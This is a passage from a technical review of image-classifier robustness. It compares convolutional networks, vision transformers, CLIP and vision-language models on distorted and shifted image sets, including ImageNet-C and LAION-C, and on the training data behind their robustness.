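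For adversarial patches, however, they found that the training recipe explained the whole gap. DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy against these attacks and an ordinary ResNet-50 had 19.7%, but training ResNet-50 on pictures with pieces of other pictures pasted in raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence than it looks, because that set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The lead also shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers trained for 300 passes and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, a convolutional network of similar accuracy but twice the size. In that comparison, DeiT-S led by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

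### Convolutional networks that borrow from transformers

Self-attention is only one of several differences between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the others one by one. They first trained an unchanged ResNet-50 with a modern recipe, for 300 passes instead of 90, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Then they altered the network itself by cutting the image into 4 × 4 patches at the start, giving each map its own filter, widening the layers, enlarging the filters to 7 × 7, and removing most of the non-linear functions and normalisation steps. Accuracy reached 81.4%, slightly above that of Swin-T, a comparable transformer. About half of the total gain came from training alone. This work produced ConvNeXt.

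Swin-T already used an idea from convolution, since it computes attention within local windows instead of across the whole image. The designs of transformers and convolutional networks had thus begun to converge, with each influencing the other.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, then tested whether such changes also improve robustness. Two of them had worked on the 2021 study, whose conclusion they now disputed. They made three changes to convolutional networks:

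- larger patches of 16 × 16 pixels at the start;
- larger filters, usually 11 × 11;
- one non-linear function and one normalisation step per block instead of three of each.

All the networks in the study were trained with the same 300-pass recipe and needed roughly the same amount of computation. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of four redesigned networks with that of Zhang's ordinary ResNet-50. The loss is the difference between the first two columns, in percentage points.

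| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Loss | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.2 | 39.4 | 37 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 78.4 | 48.8 | 30 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| Updated ResNet before the three changes | 79.7 | 52.1 | 28 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| Updated ResNet after the three changes | 79.2 | 59.1 | 20 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 57.2 | 23 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

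The redesigned network has no self-attention, yet it beat DeiT-S on every shift. All four redesigns beat DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, and a larger version beat a larger DeiT. The robustness that Bai and colleagues found therefore does not require self-attention.

The three changes also suggest that robustness can improve even when aliasing doesn't decrease. Large patches sample the image more coarsely at the start, which should make aliasing worse, yet in one of the networks they raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. One possible reason is that a filter covering 256 pixels can average out noise that a small filter passes on.

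Wang and colleagues chose the filter sizes and the layers to remove partly by comparing scores on these same test sets, whereas DeiT's designers did not tune it for them. This may somewhat inflate the redesigned networks' lead. But *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) also found that larger filters help. Enlarging ConvNeXt's filters from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 gave it good robustness, and going up to 51 × 51 improved robustness further, with little gain on ImageNet.

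Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, question whether identical training is a fair test, because a training recipe that suits one architecture can handicap another. They used each network's usual recipe, after pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection, and found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and the transformers. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) paired ConvNeXt and Swin networks of almost equal size and ImageNet accuracy. The ConvNeXt networks did better on simulated objects, even when the paired Swin network was more accurate on ImageNet.

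### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The training recipe can matter more than the choice of architecture. Dünkel and colleagues also tested DeiT3, the standard vision transformer trained with a modern recipe. Its relative corruption error was 0.61 (lower is better), compared with 0.93 for the standard version and 0.69 for ConvNeXt. All three models were of similar size and trained on the same data. Changing the transformer's training reduced the error four times as much as replacing ConvNeXt with DeiT3. The best score, 0.57, came from VMamba, a state-space model that does not rely mainly on convolution or self-attention to combine distant patches.

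Other recent studies found a modest advantage for transformers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) found that transformers as a group were more robust than most convolutional networks, although EfficientNet can reach comparable error rates. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much a model's internal representation of an image changes after an alteration such as JPEG compression. Transformer versions of CLIP were generally more stable than ResNet versions. ResNets are an old design, though, so this does not show how a modern convolutional network would do.

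Transformers do not always have the lead. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that they are hurt more than ResNets when someone subtly shifts the wave patterns that make up an image. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, the convolutional network CPolyNeXt-L, with 57 million weights, did as well on ImageNet-C as a 99-million-weight network that combines convolution with attention.

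### Brain-inspired layers and wider pooling

Some researchers have tried to fix the first layers by copying the brain. VOneNets are convolutional networks that begin with an imitation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which stays fixed while training adjusts the later layers. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the imitation as a set of striped filters, each tuned to edges of a particular orientation and fineness, with properties drawn at random from the ranges that biologists have measured. Half of the 512 channels imitate V1's simple cells, and the other half imitate its complex cells. The network then adds random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons.

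VOneNets resist adversarial attacks much better than ordinary networks, according to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024). Removing their filters for fine detail makes them more robust to blur but less robust to attacks. One later system combines several versions of the V1 layer, each suited to a particular attack or distortion, which again requires anticipating the distortion. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that such a layer helps only if its responses resemble those of real V1 neurons. The 2023 and 2024 studies both used Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide, so their results may not carry over to full-sized photographs.

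Another idea, which takes less computation, is to widen the area that pooling covers. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) did this by leaving a gap of one position between the values that each pooling window compares. They froze all the filters of a ResNeXt-50 and retrained only its last layer on small datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

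| Pictures | Ordinary pooling | Wider pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 |

Sawada and colleagues read the results as a shift from texture towards shape. The drop in performance on sketches fits this reading poorly, since sketches contain little except shape. Wider pooling may instead have given the frozen filters inputs they had not been trained on. The study did not test distorted images, so its results don't show whether wider pooling makes a network more robust.

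Designers can also build a symmetry into the network. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tested a ConvNeXt whose internal responses change predictably when the image is rotated by 90 degrees. It beat an ordinary ConvNeXt by 15.3 points when both were trained on one collection of pet photographs and tested on dogs from another, and by 2.3 points on tissue images from new hospitals. The advantage was largest when training images were scarce. On ImageNet-V2, however, a pre-trained ordinary ConvNeXt was 4.5 points ahead. A built-in symmetry therefore seems most useful when there are too few training images for the network to learn it, or when the images have no natural upright position, as with tissue samples.

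### Weaknesses that both architectures share

If convolution caused networks to rely on shortcuts, transformers should rely on them less. Pinto and colleagues checked this by repeating three tests: Shah and colleagues' test with joined digits and photographs, Xiao and colleagues' comparison of matching and random backgrounds, and the cue-conflict test, in which they counted the shape as the correct answer. BiT is a family of ResNets. All figures are percentages, except the background loss, which is in percentage points.

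| Network | Type | Digits scrambled | Photographs scrambled | Background loss | Cue-conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 48.4 | 100 | 7.0 | 31.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 48.3 | 99.9 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 48.2 | 99.9 | 3.6 | 35.2 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 48.8 | 99.6 | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 48.6 | 99.8 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
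| ViT-L | Transformer | 52.8 | 95.7 | 4.0 | 47.2 |

Every network's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing (50%) when the digits were removed, but barely changed when the photographs were. Self-attention lets a transformer use the whole image but does not ensure that it will. ConvNeXt depended on backgrounds slightly less than the transformers did. Only ViT-L did noticeably better than the other networks on cue-conflict images, and the smaller ViT-B did no better than ConvNeXt-B, so the survey's claim that self-attention brings a shape bias does not hold for transformers in general.

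Transformers also handle some distortions much worse than others. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested versions of DeiT-S that process fewer patches to save computation, using distortions that Mintun and colleagues chose because they were unlike those in ImageNet-C. With the distortions at their strongest, one version classified 69.4% of images correctly under smooth noise, but only 31.4% under sine waves and 18.7% under a distortion called inverse sparkles.

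Little of the brittleness is therefore specific to convolution. Small filters and a fine-grained first layer probably make ResNet-50 more brittle than it needs to be, but designers can change both without giving up convolution. Transformers of the same size also show the remaining loss of about 20 points on ImageNet-C, and they also rely on digits and backgrounds. A full explanation has to cover any classifier that learns from ImageNet's photographs and labels.

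## Has training on much larger image collections removed the brittleness?

Training on much larger image collections has removed only part of the brittleness. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images lose much less accuracy on new photographs, drawings and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The best of them match or beat people even on several distortions that are rare on the web, and one very large convolutional network beats the average person on most of these. But CLIP, one of the models trained on web images, recognises drawings well mainly because its training images include millions of drawings and other artworks. Strong models also still make many more mistakes on a distortion before training on it than after.

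### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers of the same length. During training, it receives batches of web images with their captions. The loss is low when each image's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's list and away from the other captions' lists. To classify a picture, researchers write a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and calculate

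p(k) = exp(cos(v, t(k)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(v, t(j)) / τ), with the sum running over all classes j.

Here v is the picture's list and t(k) is the list for the description of class k. Their cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction. The number τ, also learned in training, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "lion" and 0.25 to "tiger", and τ is 0.05, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

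Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The table compares the percentage accuracy of their best vision transformer with that of Noisy Student, the convolutional network trained with 300 million images. For the last row, they froze CLIP's image network and trained a simple classifier on its output with ImageNet's labels.

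| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 72.3 |
| CLIP, ImageNet classifier | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP scores 12 points below Noisy Student on ImageNet but well above it on artworks and drawings. Its accuracy drops 6 points on ImageNet-V2, about half the usual drop for ImageNet networks. Across seven sets of natural images, the zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%.

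The ImageNet classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, which Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress. Yet average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. It rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fine-tuned the whole image network instead, and included CLIP's convolutional versions. They measured effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what an ImageNet score predicts, with a line fitted to ImageNet networks:

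logit(predicted accuracy) = 0.76 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)).

The fourth column of the next table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on the five shifted sets above. The last column shows the result of the formula, in percentage points, calculated from these rounded accuracies.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
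| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, zero-shot | 60 | 44 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, fine-tuned | 76 | 43 | 8 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet only | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | 62 | 49 | 24 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP, fine-tuned | 78 | 48 | 11 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet only | 75 | 35 | 1 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, zero-shot | 63 | 50 | 25 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, fine-tuned | 78 | 45 | 8 |

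CLIP's ResNet-101 and its smaller transformer, ViT-B/32, have almost the same ImageNet accuracy and effective robustness. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from gaining this kind of robustness. But the gain doesn't extend to every kind of change, since the ResNet-50 version of CLIP did poorly on most artificial distortions in the 2021 comparison of 52 models.

Fine-tuning more than halved effective robustness, but the ResNets' accuracy on the shifted sets fell by only one point. Their effective robustness fell mainly because their ImageNet scores rose, which raised their predicted accuracy on the shifted sets. The transformer's accuracy on those sets fell by five points. All three fine-tuned networks were still at least 10 points more accurate on the shifted sets than the same designs trained on ImageNet alone.

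Crabbé and colleagues also looked for internal features that robust models share. They found that in most of the zero-shot models, including ResNets, a few values in the last layer were far larger than the rest. Networks trained only on ImageNet had no such outliers, so checking for them could help researchers recognise a robust model without knowing its training data. The outliers are probably not the whole cause of robustness, because they largely disappeared after fine-tuning while some of the robustness remained.

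### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: learning from captions, the loss function, the descriptions used for classification, the number of training images, and the kind of images.

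To test whether learning from captions made CLIP more robust, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their class labels. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy after a distribution shift, so learning from captions had not made CLIP more robust. Starting with the text network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

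The researchers then tried to get CLIP's robustness almost without language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that makes CLIP more robust when it is trained on them. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.

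The descriptions made no real difference either. In more than a hundred tests, Fang and colleagues changed the wording, added synonyms or surrounded the class name with random words. Some versions raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's also had little or no effective robustness.

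To judge whether the number of images matters, Fang and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that training on random subsets of a dataset changes a network's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Those experiments used far fewer than 400 million images, but the accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report also suggest that size is not decisive. By their formula, a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on CC-12M, a set of 12 million images, has an effective robustness of about 14 points, compared with 7 for one trained on the larger YFCC-15M.

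The remaining explanation is the kind of images, and Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training set is the main cause of the robustness gains. Their evidence that the choice of images matters is strong, but they did not measure diversity or show which property of the images helps. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the models in these experiments had low accuracy. The best CLIP model trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs scored only 31.5% on ImageNet without added class descriptions, so captions might still matter for much more accurate models.

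Effective robustness may also exaggerate CLIP's advantage. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, point out that the measure uses ImageNet as the ordinary test for every model, even though ImageNet is already a shift for CLIP. A network trained on ImageNet therefore has an advantage on the ordinary test, which makes its loss on shifted images look larger. When Shi and colleagues also controlled for accuracy on images like those in CLIP's training set, CLIP's advantage shrank. CLIP is still far better at recognising drawings, but this may be because it was trained on a wider range of images, not because it copes better with unfamiliar ones.

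### Have the models already seen the test conditions?

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training set contained images from 35 test sets, since such overlap could inflate its accuracy. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, and removing the duplicates from the tests rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

CLIP can still fail on simple images of a kind that is rare in its training set. It classified 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while a basic classifier using raw pixels reached 92.5%. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar digits among CLIP's training images. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness and relies on a training set so varied that most test images will resemble something in it. But a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal representations reached 99.2%, so CLIP had extracted the information needed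 to tell the digits apart but had not connected it reliably with the right descriptions.

Two later experiments tested how much CLIP depends on training images that resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which removed close matches to individual test images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The collection had first been reduced to 200 million images by removing repeats. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

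For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, all LAION images above 0.6 were removed. The test drawings were then no more similar to CLIP's training images than to ImageNet's. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on the remaining LAION images and ImageNet's training images.

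| Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| 12.4 million closest to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only about five points when the researchers removed close matches to the test drawings from its training set. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the drawings, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead. But the researchers noted that many other drawings remained in the training set. CLIP might have learned to recognize a drawn dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

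*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the second experiment, which removed drawings, paintings and other renditions from LAION. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, then trained a program to sort the whole collection. They set it so strictly that 98% of the images it accepted as photographs were photographs, which gave them 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the "artworks" in ImageNet-R, for example, look like photographs.

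The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of three CLIP models on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. Each model was trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training set, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The strict sorting also removed many ambiguous images, but this was not the main cause, since replacing some of the photographs with renditions restored the accuracy (second row). The relative loss on most rendition sets was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not solve the problem.

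The two experiments lead to different conclusions because the 2023 experiment removed only the closest matches to the test images, while the 2024 experiment removed renditions in general. By the sorting program's estimate, at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set, or about 12 million images, were still renditions after the closest matches were removed. CLIP can therefore recognise a drawing without having seen one very like it, but it needs to have seen many other drawings to do this well. Near-copying is not the main explanation for CLIP's original scores, but CLIP transfers much less from photographs to drawings than those scores suggested.

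Training on images in the test's style doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs was about as robust as those trained on mixed images. Web photographs may contain more unusual angles and backgrounds than ImageNet does, but neither experiment removed photographs with those features.

Humans also learn from far fewer examples. CLIP processed 12.8 billion images in training, counting repeats. Radford and colleagues calculate that viewing them at one per second would take 405 years.

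### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The same doubt applies to noise and blur. Web collections contain grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer shows how a model trained on them handles something new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic:** replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar average colour.
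- **Vertical lines:** redraws the picture as short, slanted line segments.
- **Glitched:** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** covers the picture with circles, stars and other shapes.
- **Stickers:** covers it with small patches from other photographs.

LAION-C has 131,040 images in 16 categories, such as snake, fruit and musical instrument. Li and colleagues give three reasons for thinking its distortions are unfamiliar. First, they easily found LAION images that look like ImageNet-C's distortions. Second, models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Third, they compared the statistics of a network's internal representations of the image sets, and LAION's distance was about 70 from LAION-C but about 40 from ImageNet-C.

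This is good evidence that LAION-C is a less familiar test than ImageNet-C, but it doesn't prove that the distortions are absent from the web. A distortion can be hard, or change a network's representation a lot, because it hides most of the object. Photo mosaics and glitch art are also established styles, so similar images may already be online.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials. The participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. In most of the 2018 experiments, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The longer viewing time should help people, so it can't explain why some models beat them.

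The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%. "Best model" is the highest of 18 individually listed scores for each distortion. ConvNeXt-XXL is a very large convolutional network trained on about two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet, with a modern training recipe.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ConvNeXt-XXL | ResNet-50 |
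|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 53.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 71.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 77.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 52.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.8 | 19.9 |

The best models are close to the best people on the first three distortions and far ahead on the other three, but people beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. Comparing the best model with the best person slightly favours the models, because the best model is chosen from 18 and the best person on each distortion from only about six. The group of people is that small because each person saw only two of the distortions. The average person is a safer comparison, and ConvNeXt-XXL beats that average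 on every distortion except stickers.

The ResNet-50 is more than 25 points behind the average person overall, although it classifies 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. ConvNeXt-XXL scores 88.6% on those photographs, about 7 points above the ResNet-50, but leads it by 35 points on LAION-C. The networks differ in design and size as well as training data, so the table doesn't show how much the extra images contributed.

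Other scores suggest that training on billions of web images is not essential. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images scored 47.1%, the same as the average person. A similar transformer trained first on two billion web images scored only 36.4%, though it also cut its input into larger patches.

### How much accuracy do the best models still leave unused?

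Models might score low on LAION-C only because the distortions have destroyed the objects. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of the stronger models, a very large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Results are in per cent.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
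| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%. The distortions had originally lowered the model's accuracy by about 43 points, roughly 30 of which were avoidable. Like the ResNet-50 networks of 2018, the transformer classifies distorted images far more accurately after training on the same distortion, though its accuracy before that training was already much higher than theirs.

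Some of the recovered accuracy may come from cues that people would not use. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify the category from what remains of the background. This would also help explain why models outperform people on the covered pictures. Another possible reason is that training for the two leading models, both from the EVA family of vision transformers, included filling in hidden parts of images.

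Higher accuracy has not made the models' mistakes much more like people's. Error consistency between models and people on LAION-C was at most about 0.45, similar to the range found for older models. But each distorted picture has only one human answer, so the study could not measure how consistent two people would be. A model that is much more accurate than people also cannot reach a very high score. The result therefore shows that the models' mistakes differ from people's, but not how far the consistency scores are from the highest level one could expect.

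### Failures in multimodal models

Vision-language models have also reached human accuracy on average but are still brittle. On a sample of LAION-C, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Both scored well below people on glitched and mosaic pictures. When GPT-4o got a picture with stickers wrong, it had usually named something shown on the stickers instead of the larger object.

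*OODBench* (2026) reports larger drops in accuracy on unfamiliar images. GPT-4o was right 86.7% of the time on familiar images, but only 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of unfamiliar ones. Judging from the scores, the questions were yes-or-no, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would get about 50%. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 70.8% on the familiar images and 62.7% on the easier unfamiliar set.

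GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026. But Saxena and colleagues found in 2026 that simply changing the resolution of an image can still greatly lower the accuracy of vision-language models. OpenCLIP, which was trained on web images, was also no more stable under one-pixel shifts than an ordinary ResNet-50.
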